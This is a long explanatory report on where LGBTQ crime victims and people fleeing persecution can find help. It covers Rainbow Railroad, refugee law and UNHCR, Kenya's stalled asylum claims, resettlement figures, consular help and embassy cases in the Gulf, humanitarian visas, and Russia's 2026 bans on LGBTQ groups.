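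People often do not realise that they count as defenders. The term depends on what someone does, not on a job or title. A volunteer who accompanies assault victims to a clinic, runs a support group or records arrests may qualify. Before ruling out the funds, an assistant can ask whether the user has done anything like this.

However, it should not encourage anyone to invent a history of activism. Funds normally ask for references from people who know the applicant's work. Rainbow Railroad also checks defenders more closely than other applicants. Caseworkers interview them a second time and contact their referees, and two managers review the application before the charity puts the person forward. Two defenders reached Canada with its help in 2024.

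This leaves few choices for an ordinary victim, such as a shop assistant in Lagos who was robbed on a date. He is not a human rights defender, has not crossed a border, and lives in a country from which Rainbow Railroad could not arrange travel in 2024. The charity may still be able to tell him whom to contact, because in 2025 it sent out information packages with practical advice and trusted contacts for Nigeria and seven other countries, including Uganda, Kenya and Egypt. The contacts may include groups he could not otherwise find.

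## Refugee law and UNHCR figures: help that begins after crossing a border

UNHCR can seldom help a victim who is still in their own country. The 1951 Refugee Convention, the main treaty on asylum, defines a refugee as someone who is outside the country of their nationality and has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The person must also be unable to rely on their own country's protection, or unwilling to do so because of that fear. The shop assistant robbed in Lagos may meet every part of this definition except being outside his country. UNHCR's *Asylum seekers* also limits the term "asylum seeker" to people who have left their country, so he is not one of those either.

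The rule follows from how states divide responsibility. Nigeria must protect people in Nigeria, and other countries owe duties to a Nigerian only once he reaches them. Their main duty is not to send him back to a place where he faces a real risk of persecution or other serious harm, a principle called non-refoulement. Walking into a foreign consulate in Lagos does not normally count as leaving Nigeria.

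UNHCR also helps some people who have not crossed a border, mainly those displaced by war inside their own country. It usually needs the government's consent, and it offers help where they are, such as shelter or support after sexual violence. UNHCR does not set up a programme in response to a robbery or a threat from a relative, but an LGBTQ victim who already lives where one operates can ask for its services. These services are also shrinking. The Standard reports that funding cuts could leave tens of thousands of survivors of sexual violence and children at serious risk in Sudan without protection services.

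An assistant should ask users which country they are citizens of, as well as where they are, because people outside their own country may be able to get help from UNHCR. A Ugandan robbed in Nairobi may be able to get this help even if he has never thought of himself as a refugee. Someone who left home for ordinary reasons can also become a refugee later, for example a student abroad whose family finds out about his boyfriend and threatens to kill him.

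### What a claim has to show

Not every crime victim who crosses a border is a refugee. Robbery by a thief who targets anyone with a good phone is not persecution under the Refugee Convention. A victim has a stronger claim to refugee status if the thief chose them for being gay and the police would refuse to help them or would arrest them.

The Convention does not mention sexual orientation, so LGBTQ applicants usually rely on the words "particular social group". In its guidance on Kenya, the UK Home Office accepts that LGBTI people there form such a group and that the state is able but unwilling to protect them effectively. But it does not think they generally face persecution, so each applicant has to prove that they are personally in danger.

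A Kenyan lesbian identified as MM managed this in Britain, where she claimed asylum in November 2024 because her family had persecuted her after discovering her sexuality. The Home Office refused the claim in July 2025, partly because it said she could live elsewhere in Kenya. In September 2026, 22 months after she applied, a tribunal judge found little risk that her family would trace her to Nairobi, but ruled that she could not reasonably be expected to move there and hide that she was a lesbian, according to Solicitors Journal's *MM v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The judge also had to treat MM's delay in claiming asylum as damaging to her credibility, so anyone who reaches Britain should get legal advice about asylum soon after arriving.

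### From registration to resettlement

An asylum seeker first has to register, which should give them access to basic services and a document to show the police. Officials then interview the applicant and decide whether they are a refugee. The last stage, for some recognised refugees, is resettlement.

UNHCR registers people and decides asylum claims in some countries, usually where the government has no working asylum system. Elsewhere the government does both, and it may criminalise same-sex acts. An applicant may then have to tell an official about a relationship that the country's law punishes.

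Some governments recognise everyone fleeing a particular war as refugees, without individual interviews. A gay man can get refugee status this way without mentioning his sexuality, but he may later need an individual decision before UNHCR can propose him for resettlement.

Where a government runs the asylum system, UNHCR staff can still ask officials about a stalled case or refer someone to a clinic or a lawyer. In Thailand, UNHCR invites LGBTQI+ people to ask for individual counselling and promises to keep what they disclose about their sexuality or gender identity strictly confidential. That promise does not cover a government's interpreter or strangers in the waiting room. An applicant can ask for a private room, and for a different interpreter if the first comes from their own community.

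UNHCR chooses which refugees to propose for resettlement, but the receiving country sets the number of places, conducts its own interviews and makes the final decision. This can take up to two or three years, according to Context, and no refugee has a right to resettlement.

### Kenya's stalled claims

Kenya is the only country in East Africa that has granted refugee status for persecution over sexual orientation or gender identity, according to *I just want to be free…* (Haggai, van Moorsel and Bonfiglio, 2025). Kenya also punishes same-sex relations with up to 14 years in prison. UNHCR decided asylum claims in Kenya on the government's behalf from 1991, and the government set up its own procedure in April 2016.

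New arrivals have 30 days to register with the Department of Refugee Services, which has offices in the two main camps and in four cities. According to UNHCR's *Refugee Status Determination*, the department interviews everyone except South Sudanese applicants, staff draft a recommendation, and the refugee commissioner decides. A rejected applicant can appeal to a committee and then to the High Court.

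John Burugu, then the commissioner, said in September 2024 that an application took about 12 months on average, according to Context's *Hopes for LGBTQ+ asylum fade as Kenya snubs 'those letters'*. At that speed, with two or three years for resettlement, a Ugandan would spend three or four years in Kenya before moving on. LGBTQ applicants may wait longer, as seven asylum seekers interviewed for *We've lost so many lives* (Ansari, 2025) had been waiting for up to six years. Burugu's average may cover only the claims his department has decided, which would exclude those still pending. In early 2025, about 219,000 asylum seekers were waiting for a decision.

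UNHCR told Context that Kenya used to normally recognise LGBTQ applicants as refugees, but that since 2021 officials have increasingly kept their claims on hold. Burugu denied that sexuality could help anyone who did not otherwise qualify. At a conference in August 2024 he said that Kenya accepted people persecuted for their social group, "but nothing to do with those letters", meaning LGBTQ. Kenya's refugee law covers members of a social group, so a court might well disagree with him, but applicants whose claims are on hold have no decision to appeal against.

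Registration has also become harder. According to Kenyans.co.ke's *UN Faults Kenya for Blocking LGBTQ+ Refugees Seeking to Move to Canada*, UNHCR has heard since late 2023 that officials have at times refused or delayed registering people with such claims, although the government has never announced a suspension.

Rainbow Railroad's *Queer Forced Displacement in Kenya* describes how this happens in practice. The charity and ORAM held a two-day meeting in Nairobi in October 2025. The first day was a closed session for 22 refugees, activists and staff of local groups. About 43 people attended the second day, including diplomats and UN officials. Of the 21 people from the first day who answered a survey, nine were Kenyan and seven Ugandan, and ten had been forcibly displaced.

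Participants said officials had told applicants that sexual orientation "is not allowed" as a reason for asylum. One service provider said officials in camps such as Kakuma told LGBTQ people to change their case or add other problems to it. A legal services provider said the department stalls claims instead of refusing them, and that some applicants would rather be refused. An interpreter who had worked in the interviews had seen other Ugandans get decisions while LGBTQ Ugandans had received no approvals since 2019.

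Someone who fled both a war and a violent family can truthfully mention both. Inventing another reason for fleeing is dangerous because the false account stays on file and may contradict what the applicant later tells a resettlement country. Applicants should speak to a legal-aid group before changing their case.

The meeting cannot show how often officials refuse or stall a claim, because ORAM and local advisers helped choose the participants, the sessions were in English, and nobody living in a camp attended. The interpreter's account may also be too bleak, since a Rainbow Railroad manager told Ansari in early 2025 that there was evidence of some recent progress on LGBTQ cases. Still, the main finding is consistent with what UNHCR has said and with Haggai and colleagues' 35 interviews with displaced LGBTQ people in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kakuma, who generally found it hard to get documents.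 Rainbow Railroad also published criticism of itself, reporting that one participant had been in contact with the charity for three years and had received only general information by email.

Refugees without documents are easy targets for further crime. Participants described a ring of police officers who sought out queer refugees and demanded bribes from them for having no identity cards. One refugee never reported a robbery for fear of arrest. Someone who leaves Kampala to escape dangerous police may therefore have the same problem in Nairobi, with less money and fewer friends.

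### Danger in Kakuma camp

Kenya generally requires asylum seekers to live in camps. Kakuma, in the north-west, had more than 298,000 residents in early 2025. Ansari reports that, in a 2021 survey by ORAM and Rainbow Railroad, 83% of 58 LGBTQ respondents had been physically assaulted in the camp and 26% had been sexually assaulted. These percentages represent about 48 and 15 people, so Rainbow Railroad overgeneralises by applying them to all LGBTI refugees in Kakuma.

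Amnesty International and the Kenyan organisation National Gay and Lesbian Human Rights Commission interviewed 41 people between 2018 and February 2023, according to Africanews' *Kenya LGBTQ refugees face serious human rights violations says Amnesty* (2023). Of the 38 LGBTQ refugees in the study, 31 had experienced threats or attacks, including rape, stabbings and arson. The researchers documented only one case that the police had investigated.

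When Winnie, a lesbian who ran a market stall, reported that a group had destroyed it and injured her child, the police told her to find the attackers and bring them to the station (Amnesty International, *Kenya*, 2023). In *I could see the trauma in his eyes* (Okata, 2026), lesbian mothers who had fled Uganda said their children faced stigma and bullying in the camp.

UNHCR has tried to make the camp safer. In 2018 it moved 200 asylum seekers to Nairobi after violent attacks, but such moves have become rare and need the government's approval. A UNHCR briefing from January 2024, quoted in *UNHCR publishes a new briefing note on LGBTIQ+ refugees and asylum-seekers* (2024), mentions extra police patrols and community volunteers. Patrols may do little for residents who see the police as a threat.

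Leaving the camp can also damage a claim. An Amnesty researcher told Ansari that the department usually handles a case in the place where the applicant is registered, and that someone who stays away for more than two weeks risks detention. Kevin, a transgender man from Uganda, got an interview in his third year at Kakuma but left before he received a decision. To find out what happened to his claim, he would have to go back to the camp where other refugees beat him. He lives in hiding in Nairobi, where police have repeatedly raided shelters for LGBTQ refugees.

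Haggai and colleagues found that people in Kakuma had better access to asylum information and procedures than people in the cities, but less anonymity. A new arrival should therefore ask UNHCR or a legal-aid group about permission to live outside the camps before deciding where to register.

More than 450 LGBTQ people left Kenya's Kakuma camp for South Sudan in 2024, partly because of rumours that resettlement was faster there. By December, 28 of them had reached the United States, which suspended refugee admissions the following month. The South Sudanese camp held more than five times its intended number of residents, and South Sudan had also barred the registration of asylum claims based on sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME.

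### The position in 2026

Kenya still had a "de facto freeze" on LGBTQ claims in November 2026, according to *Experiences of LGBTQIA+ refugees and asylum seekers in Kenya* (Bruce, 2026), a summary of two years of research by the PRIDE Centre, which works on LGBTQ people in emergencies. More people may soon make claims there. *Urgent need to protect and assist LGBTQIA+ refugees and asylum seekers* (Bruce, 2026) calls on aid agencies to reach thousands of LGBTQ people fleeing fighting in Ethiopia's Oromia and Somali regions.

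In March 2025 the government launched the Shirika Plan to turn the camps into ordinary towns over 11 years. Refugees could choose to live elsewhere and find jobs, and the government would settle long-pending asylum claims. This would remove some of the worst features of the present system, and a man who runs a safe house for LGBTQ Ugandans told Context that integration was a good idea. But the plan does not mention LGBTQ refugees, and people the department refuses to register may gain nothing from it.

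Parliament has not yet decided on the Family Protection Bill, which would punish people who support LGBTQ people. If it becomes law, it could threaten the groups that help refugees with shelter and legal advice.

### How few refugees resettle

Even recognised refugees rarely get a resettlement place. UNHCR (2026) reports that about 37,000 refugees left for a new country with its help in 2025, down from more than 116,000 in 2024. It had estimated that more than 2.9 million would need resettlement in 2025, so departures covered about 1.3% of the need.

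| Year | Refugees estimated to need resettlement | Departures with UNHCR's help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2.4 million | More than 116,000 | About 4.8% |
| 2025 | More than 2.9 million | About 37,000 | About 1.3% |

UNHCR attributes the fall to countries that paused admissions, tightened their criteria or built up backlogs. A quick recovery is unlikely because UNHCR proposed only about 35,000 refugees for resettlement in 2025, according to its *Projected Global Resettlement Needs 2027*, and many of those who leave in the next few years will come from that group. The number of places fell again in 2026.

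The 2.9 million is a forecast of how many refugees will need resettlement, based largely on assessments in host countries. Most of these people never had a case submitted to a resettlement country, so the 1.3% is not an individual refugee's chance of resettlement.

Being LGBTQ does not by itself qualify someone for resettlement, though UNHCR's 2024 briefing on Kenya says the agency can propose some LGBTIQ+ refugees because of their particular vulnerabilities. UNHCR prioritises refugees with legal or physical protection problems, women and children at risk, and survivors of violence or torture. A transgender woman raped in a camp may fit several of these categories, so she should tell UNHCR about the attack even if the police never recorded it. UNHCR also asks countries to decide faster on LGBTQ people with heightened protection concerns, a spokesperson told Context, but most countries do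 not prioritise sexual minorities.

None of this helps someone whose claim Kenya has put on hold, because UNHCR can propose only refugees whom Kenya has recognised. The Canadian pathway that Rainbow Railroad uses does not require UNHCR to recognise applicants first, but Kenyans.co.ke reports that Kenya's restrictions have also affected refugees bound for Canada.

Long waits and scarce resettlement places encourage fraud. UNHCR, the Kenyan government and the organisations working with them charge nothing for registration, interviews or resettlement, so anyone who sells an earlier appointment or a place on a list is a swindler. An LGBTQ refugee who confides in a swindler also risks blackmail.

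### What the cuts mean for a new arrival

UNHCR's available funding fell from $5.2 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2025, according to The Standard, and the agency cut nearly 5,000 jobs, more than a quarter of its workforce. By the end of July 2026 it had received 32% of the $8.5 billion it said it needed for the year, and it warned that nearly 8.3 million people could lose its help. The agency has also closed some offices and downsized others.

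The cuts have slowed registration too. In Chad, 319,000 refugees face delays that leave them without the documents they need to get services. An LGBTQ refugee among them might not be able to see a caseworker in private, let alone ask for resettlement.

Before recommending UNHCR, an assistant should check that it still has an office in the country and find out who registers new arrivals. In Kenya, UNHCR has a toll-free line in several languages. Without explaining why they fled, callers can ask how to register and whether they can speak to someone privately.

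### What the totals leave out

Neither the 37,000 departures nor the 2.9 million estimate shows how many of the refugees were LGBTQ. Even in Kenya, nobody has a reliable count. The Kenyan government told Context that it has no figure. UNHCR estimated 1,000 in 2021 and about 800 in January 2024, although Uganda had passed its Anti-Homosexuality Act in between. Rights groups cited by Rainbow Railroad think the true number could be as high as 5,000.

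The lower estimate covers people who asked for protection because of their sexuality or gender identity. It would leave out someone whom officials refused to register, a Ugandan who gave another reason for fleeing, or a South Sudanese lesbian who never had an individual interview. The higher figure is a guess that may include some of these people.

Without a count, nobody can tell whether LGBTQ refugees are resettled more or less often than others. Refugees with recognised status and an urgent need for protection may have a much better chance than 1.3%, but those whom the host government will not register have almost no chance through UNHCR. Annual departure figures also do not show how long refugees wait. One transgender woman whom Rainbow Railroad helped to resettle had spent 13 years in Kenya.

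## Consular law and recorded cases: what embassies can do

How much an embassy will do for a victim depends largely on the victim's citizenship. Foreigners can ask their own embassy for help with almost anything except the criminal case, but those who are also citizens of the country they are in may get less help.

### Citizens abroad

The rules come from the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Refworld, UNHCR's legal database, publishes the text. Article 5 lists consular functions, including helping nationals, issuing them travel documents and arranging for someone to represent them in court. Under Article 36, police must tell detained foreigners without delay that they can contact their consulate, and must notify the consulate if they ask. Consular officers may visit detainees, write to them and arrange a lawyer, but must not act for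 anyone who expressly objects.

Governments differ in how much consular help they give. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) can give a victim the names of local lawyers, interpreters and clinics, and staff sometimes go with the victim to the police. With the victim's consent, they can also contact family or complain to the authorities about mistreatment. They treat anyone who has been raped as vulnerable and give them priority. But according to the FCDO's *Consular assistance*, staff cannot investigate a crime, pay for a lawyer, get anyone out of prison or interfere in a court case, and British citizens have no legal right to their help.

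According to the same 2022 guidance, consular staff support 20,000 to 25,000 people a year, of whom about 5,000 are in detention and 1,000 are victims of crime. Staff also provide about 30,000 emergency travel documents a year. A robbery victim who just wants to go home may need only this document, and he can probably get it without explaining how he met the thief. Before going to the police for a report, he should ask the consulate whether it needs one.

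Travellers whose own country has no embassy or consulate where they are can sometimes use another country's embassy. The FCDO says Britain may help other Commonwealth citizens in this position. EU citizens can go to the embassy of any member state.

### Dual nationals, and people who fear their own embassy

The FCDO does not normally help dual nationals in the country of their other nationality, such as a British-Nigerian in Nigeria, because that country can treat them as its own citizens. Yet this may be where they need help most. The FCDO may make an exception for someone who is vulnerable if there are special humanitarian or human-rights reasons, and its examples include forced marriage and charges that carry the death penalty. A British-Ugandan lesbian in Uganda whose relatives are forcing her to marry therefore has reason to ask for help and mention the marriage. In a third country,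 such as Qatar, she could usually get full British support, even if she had travelled on her Ugandan passport.

Some people have a second nationality through a parent or marriage without knowing it, and an assistant can ask about this. The legal scholar Wojcik argues that consulates can and should receive notice when police arrest a dual national, because the right to notification belongs to the consulate's country as well as to the detainee. A lawyer could use this argument with a reluctant embassy, though it would not oblige the embassy to act.

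Foreigners from criminalising countries may have good reason to avoid their own embassy. A Ugandan arrested in Dubai after a date with a man might not want Ugandan diplomats to know why. Under the Vienna Convention he can decline to have them notified, but some countries have separate agreements that require notification even if the detainee objects, as the FCDO's *Information pack for British nationals arrested or detained in Qatar* warns. The US State Department instructs American police never to tell a consulate that a detainee is a refugee or has asked for asylum. Police elsewhere may be less careful, so asylum seekers may be safer speaking to UNHCR or a lawyer before contacting their own government.

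### How embassies handled four cases

Newspapers and governments have documented several cases in which foreigners in the Gulf faced prosecution or suspicion after reporting a rape or going on a date.

| Person and place | First recorded help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| French boy of 15, Dubai, 2007 | Consulate's lawyer, soon after his mother called | Arrests within hours; boy left about 12 weeks after the attack |
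| Dutch woman, Qatar, 2016 | Prison visit, reportedly after three weeks | Three months in custody, suspended sentence, deportation |
| Mexican woman, Qatar, 2021 | Consul went with her to the police the next day | Back in Mexico after 19 days; judge ended the case against her after ten months |
| British-Mexican man, Qatar, 2024 | Visit two days after his arrest | Six weeks in custody, drug conviction, departure after six months |

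Manuel Guerrero Aviña, a British-Mexican man, had lived in Doha for seven years. On 4 February 2024 he went down to the lobby of his building to meet a man from Grindr and found police officers there. His family believes officers had created the Grindr profile and planted drugs in his flat. Qatar insisted the case was only about drugs.

According to the Mexican government's published list of its embassy's actions, reproduced in HIV Justice Network's *Qatar* (2024), staff visited Guerrero in custody on 6 February, 5 March and 12 March, helped with translation and medicine, and put him in touch with a lawyer. Amnesty International's *Qatar*, which describes the same weeks from Guerrero's side, reports that officers threatened to whip him if he did not unlock his phone, and made him put his thumbprint on a confession in Arabic, which he could not read. It also reports that he got no legal advice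 until 15 March and no HIV medicine for a month. Both accounts could be true, because a consul can find a prisoner a lawyer but cannot make the police let the lawyer in. Still, four weeks is a long gap between the first two visits to a man who needed daily medicine.

Having two embassies also caused confusion. The Mexican embassy said that Britain had to deal with the Qatari authorities because Guerrero had registered in Qatar as British, The Advocate reported, although Mexican diplomats visited him first. In May, the human-rights organisation FairSquare joined a rally in London to demand that Britain do more. A week later, the British government told Parliament that it could not interfere in another country's courts but would raise welfare concerns if a detainee agreed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Manuel Guerrero* (2024). The court upheld his sentence on appeal, and in August diplomats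 from both countries went with him to the airport. A dual national arrested in a third country should contact both embassies and ask which will take the lead.

The Mexican woman, an economist working for the organisers of the football World Cup, reported that an acquaintance had broken into her flat and assaulted her. The consul went with her to the police, and she had a medical report. That night the police called her back and brought in the attacker, who said she was his girlfriend. They questioned her for three hours. She came under investigation for sex outside marriage, which carried up to seven years in prison and possibly 100 lashes.

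According to the Mexican Foreign Ministry's *Legal proceedings against a Mexican woman in Qatar*, the embassy supported the woman's sexual assault complaint, interpreted for her and helped her leave. Her own account, reported in Mexico News Daily's *Sexual assault victim sentenced to 100 lashes, 7 years jail*, was very different. Despite the headline, no court had sentenced her. She wrote that none of the embassy's staff spoke Arabic or knew the local law, and that the consul had urged her to pursue the complaint without suggesting that she see a lawyer first. She credited her employer with getting her out of Qatar. After she published her account in February 2022, the foreign minister met her and the government began paying for her lawyer.

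The consulate's lawyer seems to have made more difference in Dubai. The French boy, who said three men had raped him at knifepoint, had already spent three hours alone with the police. According to his mother, they neither recorded nor translated his statement. A police doctor suggested that he was hiding his homosexuality. Time (2007) reported that the lawyer persuaded the police to take a new statement, and that they arrested two men within hours. But according to The Advocate (2007), French diplomats later warned that the boy might be prosecuted for homosexual acts, so he left the country in early October. The authorities then said they would not charge him, and a court sentenced two of the attackers to 15 years.

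Few victims could expect the same treatment. The boy was a minor and had seen the car's number plate, and his mother was a political journalist whose contacts got word to President Sarkozy. But both cases support getting legal advice before making a statement, even when a consul is willing to accompany the victim.

The women's cases did not involve same-sex relations, but where sex outside marriage is banned, authorities can also treat a rape complaint as a confession. The Dutch woman reported a rape to police in Qatar in March 2016 and was still in custody when a court convicted her in June. DutchNews' *Dutch woman held in jail after reporting rape to be deported* (2016) reports that members of the Dutch parliament were concerned by a claim that the embassy had taken three weeks to visit her. The ambassador later attended court and promised to get her out quickly, according to The Express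 Tribune's *Qatar hands suspended sentence to Dutch woman who made rape complaint*. In Dubai in 2013, a court sentenced a Norwegian woman to 16 months after she reported a rape, and the authorities pardoned her after an international outcry, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norwegian rape victim is sentenced, then 'pardoned' in Dubai*.

Publicity seems to have helped in several of these cases. But a press campaign also outs a gay victim, perhaps to relatives who live in the country, so the family should not start one without the victim's agreement. The cases also don't show how well embassies usually perform, because a consul who quietly replaces a passport and drives someone to the airport doesn't make the news.

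### Why an embassy is rarely a place of asylum

A local citizen who takes refuge in a foreign embassy is still in his own country. Under the Vienna Convention, police may not enter a consulate's offices without permission, and a similar rule protects embassies. Someone inside is therefore safe from arrest as long as the diplomats let him stay, but he cannot reach an airport unless the host government agrees.

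The leading case on embassy asylum concerns Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician accused of military rebellion, who entered the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave safely. In the *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950), the International Court of Justice ruled by 14 votes to two that Colombia could not decide for both countries whether his offence was political, and by 15 to one that Peru did not have to let him leave.

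The judges reasoned that a state can give a refugee asylum on its own soil without infringing the sovereignty of the country he fled. Sheltering him in an embassy removes him from the reach of the local courts, so it needs a specific legal basis. Colombia relied on a 1928 treaty between American states that allowed such asylum only for political offenders in urgent cases. Haya de la Torre had waited three months after the rebellion, and the judges found by ten votes to six that his case was not urgent. He remained in the embassy until 1954.

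The judgment leaves room for two exceptions. An embassy could protect a political offender if the government was using the courts as a cover for arbitrary action, and neither country disputed that it could shelter such a person from a violent crowd. A gay man chased by a mob has a similar need, but he is not a political offender, and the treaty bound only the American states that had joined it. Few governments outside Latin America recognise a right to asylum in embassies. A host government would probably also describe a trial under its ban on same-sex relations as the normal operation of its courts.

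Diplomats might still let someone wait inside until a crowd disperses. But guards may turn them away at the gate, so an embassy is worth trying only if it is the nearest safe building.

### Humanitarian visas

A visa is a more realistic request, but governments are generally free to refuse it. In October 2016 a Syrian couple from Aleppo with three small children applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas to travel to Belgium and claim asylum there. Belgium refused within six days. In its *Judgment in Case C-638/16 PPU X and X v État belge* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that EU visa law covers only stays of up to 90 days. Since the family wanted to stay longer, only national law applied, and the EU's charter of rights did not protect them. Member states may grant humanitarian visas but do not have to.

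Another Syrian family, also refused visas in Beirut, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled that the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover visa applications at embassies, according to its *The European Convention on Human Rights does not apply to visa applications* (2020).

Some countries do have national schemes. Switzerland stopped accepting asylum claims at its embassies in 2012 but kept a humanitarian visa for people in immediate and serious danger. France can grant a visa to someone who intends to claim asylum there, though nobody has a right to one. German law allows the government to admit people from abroad on urgent humanitarian grounds. Governments can tighten such schemes quickly, so an assistant should check the current rules before mentioning one. Visa statistics do not usually record applicants' sexuality, so they can't show how often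 LGBTQ victims get visas.

Someone who applies for a tourist visa instead will normally be turned down if he admits that he plans to claim asylum. If he hides the plan, he has lied to a government that may later have to decide whether he is credible.

### What diplomats can still do for local citizens

An embassy can help local people without admitting them to the country it represents. A diplomat who works on human rights may know which local groups are still active, or may raise a case privately with a minister. EU guidelines encourage embassies to attend the trials of human rights defenders and visit them in detention. An observer cannot speak for the defence, but a judge who knows diplomats are watching may be more careful. Attendance can harm the defendant if prosecutors portray them as an agent of the West, so the defence lawyer should decide whether to ask for it.

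Embassies can also give small grants to local groups, which may help an ordinary victim more than any meeting with a diplomat. Victims are more likely to benefit from embassy support through a local group that already knows someone at the embassy. An unexpected email to the general enquiries address will probably get only a standard reply about visas.

The United States has largely withdrawn from this kind of diplomacy. In February 2025 it left the UN LGBTI Core Group, a group of countries that have pledged to support LGBTQ rights. The following month it left a similar group that it had helped found in 2016 within the Organization of American States. A State Department spokesperson said this was in line with the president's executive orders, according to Washington Blade's *US withdraws from OAS LGBTI Core Group* (2025). In 2025 the State Department also dropped the section on abuses against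 LGBTQ people from its annual human-rights reports, for which embassies collect information.

*US withdraws from UN LGBTI Core Group* (Watermark Out News, 2025) lists 41 remaining member states, including Britain, France, Canada, Brazil and South Africa. The group was still calling for decriminalisation worldwide in November 2025 (UN LGBTI Core Group, 2025). Membership is a weak guide to which embassies might be receptive, because it reflects a government's position at the UN and not what its consular staff will do for a stranger who asks for help.

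It still makes sense for an American who has been robbed or arrested to contact the US embassy. In 2026 the State Department continued to advise citizens detained abroad to ask the authorities to notify the embassy. A transgender American replacing a lost passport should ask what sex the new one will show, because in November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to issue passports showing only the holder's sex at birth. A passport that does not match the traveller's appearance could cause trouble at the airport.

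Advice to contact an embassy was never likely to get a Ugandan or a Nigerian a visa or a place to stay. It made some sense when the embassy funded local groups and collected reports of abuse. Now that the grants have ended and the annual reports leave out LGBTQ abuses, an assistant should suggest a local group first and let the group decide whether any embassy is worth approaching.

### The risks of contacting an embassy

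The law protects a consulate's files better than the people who visit it. Under the Vienna Convention, the host government may not search consular archives or correspondence, and staff do not have to testify about their work. But the convention guarantees much less protection to employees who are citizens of the host country. These employees often answer the phone or interpret, and they may know the victim's family. An honorary consul, who represents a foreign country part-time, may be a local businessman. A victim can ask to speak to a diplomat from the embassy's own country before giving any details.

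Entering an embassy can also be risky because host governments have a duty to protect diplomatic buildings, so the officers at the gate may belong to the police force that the victim is trying to avoid. They may check identity cards or notice who comes back. It is usually safer to call or write first, from a phone that neither the attacker nor the family can check, and ask whether a visit is necessary. If it is, the victim can truthfully tell a guard that they have a consular appointment. A local citizen carrying printed threats or photographs could be in trouble if an officer searches their bag.

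Embassies' lists of lawyers need checking too, because a listed lawyer may refuse LGBTQ cases or fail to keep them confidential. In Uganda, many private lawyers refuse such clients. The victim can ask the consulate whether it has sent anyone with a similar case to the lawyer, and ask a local group what it knows about them. On the first call to the lawyer, the victim can ask about experience and fees without giving a name or describing what happened.

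Relatives may also call the embassy when someone disappears, and they may not know that the person is LGBTQ. A detained or injured person should therefore tell consular staff at the first contact who can be told where they are and who can be told why.

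## Case reports: groups that are closed, banned, fake or infiltrated

Between March and July 2026, Russian courts banned at least 11 organisations that helped LGBTQ people. One of them, the Russian LGBT Network, later warned that any connection with it could put people at risk, including those it had helped. A victim who finds a banned group in an old directory could make their situation worse by writing to it. Swindlers and informers are harder to spot because there is no court ruling to identify them.

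### The Russian bans

Russia repealed its ban on sex between men in 1993, and same-sex acts remain legal there. But in November 2023 its Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, although no such organisation exists. The Justice Ministry has since used that ruling to sue real groups, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site.

| Banned in 2026 | Organisation | Court |
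|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Coming Out | St Petersburg |
| 7 April | LGBT Resource Centre | Sverdlovsk region |
| 22 April | Parni Plus (a news outlet) | Orel |
| 23 April | Moscow Community Center for LGBT+ Initiatives | Moscow |
| 24 April | Irida | Samara |
| 27 April | Russian LGBT Network | St Petersburg |
| 29 April | Kallisto | Yaroslavl region |
| 4 May | Centre T | Moscow |
| 19 May | T9 NSK | Novosibirsk |
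| June | Alliance of Straights and LGBT for Equality | St Petersburg |
| Early July | SK SOS | Not announced |

Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) gives the dates of the first nine bans on groups, and Interfax's *Суд Петербурга признал экстремистским "Альянс гетеросексуалов и ЛГБТ за равноправие"* (2026) reports the tenth. Taking part in a banned group is punishable by up to six years in prison, donating to one by up to eight years, and leading one by up to 12.

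The Russian LGBT Network had offered legal, psychological and emergency help since 2006. It became best known for getting people out of Chechnya, a Russian republic where in 2017 security forces began rounding up and torturing men they thought were gay. David Isteev, who worked for the Network, said in 2020 that it had got about 200 people out of the republic and helped 136 of them leave Russia. After the court banned it in April, the Network promised to carry on. On 17 August it announced it would close, according to Watermark Out News' *Russian LGBTQ+ rights group to shut down* (2026).

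Isteev now runs SK SOS, which has helped LGBTQ people and victims of domestic violence in the North Caucasus since 2021. The court that banned SK SOS did not tell the group about the case, and a letter reached Isteev nearly a month after the ruling, according to Radio Svoboda's *Группа "СК SOS" сообщила, что её признали экстремистской*. By then the group had no staff or volunteers left in Russia and had stopped accepting donations from Russian bank cards. It still gives advice and evacuates people. In the first months of 2026 it received more than 350 requests, more than in all of 2025.

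The two groups disagree about the danger to people who ask for help. SK SOS said that receiving help does not currently count as taking part in its activities, so contacting it has no legal consequences in itself, according to Meduza's *Кризисную группу СК SOS объявили «экстремистской» организацией* (2026). The known prosecutions support this so far. By May, Human Rights Watch had found nine convictions linked to the 2023 ruling, for acts such as leading a group, activism, sharing content and organising drag shows. At least 25 more people were facing charges. The longest sentences have gone to people accused of organising. After an appeal, the sentences of three people who ran a bar in Orenburg ranged from two years to six years ten months, according to Interfax's *Суд в Оренбурге смягчил наказания по делу об участии в запрещенном движении*.

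But the Network's warning is also reasonable. Judges have heard some of these cases in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how broadly they interpret "taking part". SK SOS itself said only that its assurance held for now. Police who find messages to a banned group on someone's phone can also out or blackmail the owner without charging them. For a woman in Chechnya whose brothers are threatening to kill her, writing to SK SOS is probably still the lesser risk. A man in Moscow who has been robbed on a date may do better with a lawyer who has no link to a banned group. Neither should send the group money, even in thanks.

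Sharing a group's posts is risky too. Mediazona's *“Homos‑masturbators” strike back* (2026) reports that a court fined a pensioner in Kurgan for a rainbow flag on her social media page. She had posted it to mock LGBTQ people and supported the ban, but had not cleared out her photo albums for 13 years.

The official lists lag behind the courts. In late July SK SOS was still missing from the Justice Ministry's register of extremist organisations. The Insider's *В «экстремистский» реестр Росфинмониторинга внесли «ОВД-Инфо» и «Револьт-центр»* reports that OVD-Info, which gives legal aid to people facing political prosecution, appeared on a separate list kept by the state's financial monitoring agency, although nobody had announced a ruling against it. The Insider warned that thousands of people who had donated to OVD-Info or used its lawyers could now face prosecution. An assistant that finds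 no ban on a Russian group should therefore say that it found none, not that the group is legal.

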